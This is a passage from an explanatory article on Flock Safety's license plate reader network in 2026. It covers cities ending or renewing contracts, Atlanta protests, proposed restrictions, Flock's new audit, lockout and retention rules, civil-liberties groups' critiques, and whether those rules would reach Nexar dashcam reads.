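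The Los Angeles Police Department's contract with Flock expired in July 2026. The department said it planned to stop using Flock until it had resolved its concerns about data ownership, privacy, security and sharing. Denver had dropped the company in February and hired Axon to run its plate readers, with new rules on retaining data and sharing it with federal authorities.

Opposition has also come from conservative places. Lago Vista, a Texas community that Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, voted unanimously in August to end its contract. A photograph with Primack's article shows that Lincoln Park, a Detroit suburb, put black plastic bags over its cameras in October while the city council considered what to do.

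Cox (2026) writes in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* that the national database is one of the main reasons police buy Flock's cameras and also the company's most controversial feature. If Flock made sharing much harder, it would address a common complaint, but small departments would have less reason to choose it over a competitor.

Some officials have had second thoughts about dropping Flock. Austin ended its contract in June 2025. After a series of shootings across the city, Mayor Kirk Watson, a Democrat, said in May 2026 that the technology could have helped police find the three suspects faster.

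### Protests in Atlanta

Opponents of plate readers gathered at Atlanta City Hall on August 18, during a national week of action against the devices. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta activists push back against expanding Flock camera network* quoted a speaker who compared their campaign to the fight against "cop city", the opponents' name for Atlanta's police training center.

The protesters' coalition said that Atlanta's network had grown from 3,300 cameras in 2021 to more than 28,600. Those can't all be Flock plate readers, since they would make up nearly a quarter of the company's cameras nationwide. The figure probably includes many ordinary security cameras.

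An activist at a separate protest outside an Atlanta conference told WSB-TV that the arrests raised the question of how many offenders had not been caught. The question is reasonable because many departments began auditing searches only recently.

Mistaken stops have added to the anger. *Flock was founded in Atlanta* (Rose and Hurley, 2026) describes the stop of Alex Wittlin, a 26-year-old television technician who passes 22 cameras on his six-mile drive home. On May 3, police from Dunwoody and neighboring Doraville pulled over his red Pontiac Firebird, drew their guns, handcuffed him and asked why he was beating his wife, though he isn't married.

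### What lawmakers and campaigners proposed

Republican members of the US House of Representatives filed at least two bills in July 2026 to restrict plate readers. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, has proposed limiting funding for them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group in Washington, has called for a ban. None of this seems to have led to a federal law so far.

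A limit on federal funding would mainly affect police departments that use grants to buy or search plate readers. It wouldn't stop a company like Nexar from collecting plate reads with private dashcams and selling access to them. A ban could stop the collection, but only if it covered private cameras, and the companies would probably challenge it under the First Amendment.

Georgia state senator John Albers, a Republican, has called for more oversight of the cameras. Any bill would have to wait until the legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027, unless the governor called a special session.

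### Flock's answer

Flock says that most officers use its system properly and that it can catch those who don't. "We trust law enforcement to do the right thing," Josh Thomas, its communications chief, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution for a July story (AJC, 2026). Thomas added that departments should expose corrupt officers and hold them accountable.

The reforms that Langley announced on August 13 do not rely on trust alone. Besides shortening the default retention period and requiring case codes, they require all police customers to adopt Audit Assistance by the end of 2026. More than a third had already done so voluntarily. Flock will also lock out any user whose searches meet its definition of abnormal behavior until an administrator has reviewed the searches.

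Langley's position has changed too. He called the DeFlock movement "terrorists" and later apologized. In August he told the BBC that civil-liberties groups were right to want a case number for every search.

The lockout may be the most useful of the new rules, because it can interrupt an officer who keeps looking up the same person. Case codes will help mainly where supervisors compare them with the case files.

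In its reply to Langley, the ACLU (2026) pointed out that nobody outside Flock has evaluated Audit Assistance. The arrests show that the tool can catch officers who misuse the system, but nobody knows how many do, so it could be catching 95% of them or 5%. Independent evaluators could test it without much difficulty by reviewing a random sample of searches by hand and counting how many of the improper ones the tool had flagged.

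The ACLU was more positive about the seven-day default, although it would prefer 48 hours. Its main worry was Evidence Mode, the exception for active cases. The change could be a real improvement if police can preserve only reads that are evidence in a particular case. But if a search automatically preserves everything it returns, the system could keep more data about innocent people than before. Langley described detectives preserving "specific" data for an active investigation, which fits a narrow exception better.

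The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) considered the retention change the most important reform. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) noted that Flock has sometimes charged customers extra to keep plate reads longer, so cost may persuade some cities to accept seven days. But EFF still wants police to get a warrant before searching a car's past movements, and it questioned what would stop Flock from reversing the changes later.

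Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, also wants judges to approve searches and called the reforms "window dressing". That is too harsh if the aim is to catch officers who stalk people, since audits have already led to arrests. It is fairer if the concern is that police shouldn't have this much data, because none of the changes would require a warrant.

Chuck Wexler, who runs the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing think tank, expects department policies to matter more than anything Flock changes. In Hall County, for example, the sheriff promised in September to cut the number of people with access to Flock from 124 to 24, give the remaining users special training, and shorten data retention from 30 days to seven. Flock's new rules don't require existing customers to cut users or shorten retention.

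Langley also defended the cameras by writing that the technology assists in "more than one million crimes solved annually". That overstates Flock's own survey estimate of about a million investigations, not solved crimes.

Many local governments accept the basic argument. Dunwoody's council voted unanimously in April to renew its contract, despite residents' objections and the news about Flock's sales demonstrations. Before the vote, Mayor Lynn Deutsch had the city's lawyers rework the contract. She credits Flock's products with reducing crime. Atlanta has also kept its cameras, though Mayor Andre Dickens proposed changes to the city's policy after the audit.

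When Flock announced its latest layoffs on December 2, it promised a new product within weeks to address misuse. It didn't explain how the product would work.

### Would the new rules cover dashcams?

Langley's announcement doesn't mention cameras that belong to other companies or to private drivers. Some of the new rules apply to officers who search Flock's database, so they would probably cover any plate read in it. Others depend on who controls the camera, and it isn't clear who would have controlled the dashcams under the Nexar plan.

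| Rule | What it applies to | Would it cover dashcam reads? |
|---|---|---|
| Case codes | Police searches | Yes, in Flock's own search system |
| Audit Assistance and lockouts | Police accounts | Yes, in Flock's own search system |
| Seven-day default | New police customers' contracts | Not automatically |
| Limits on offenses for outside searches | Cameras that a city shares | Unclear, since no city would control the dashcams |

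An officer who repeatedly searched for a former partner could therefore have triggered a lockout even if every result came from a dashcam. But a city could have blocked immigration searches only on its own cameras, and would have had no obvious way to block searches of plates read by a dashcam in an Uber driving through its streets.

Flock's promise that customers own their data would have done little to help drivers. Nexar would presumably have been the customer or partner in the deal, so it would have decided how long to keep the reads and who could search them, unless its contract with Flock gave drivers a say.

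Flock's case codes, audits and lockouts wouldn't have applied if Nexar had stored the license plate reads on its own servers and let police search them there.
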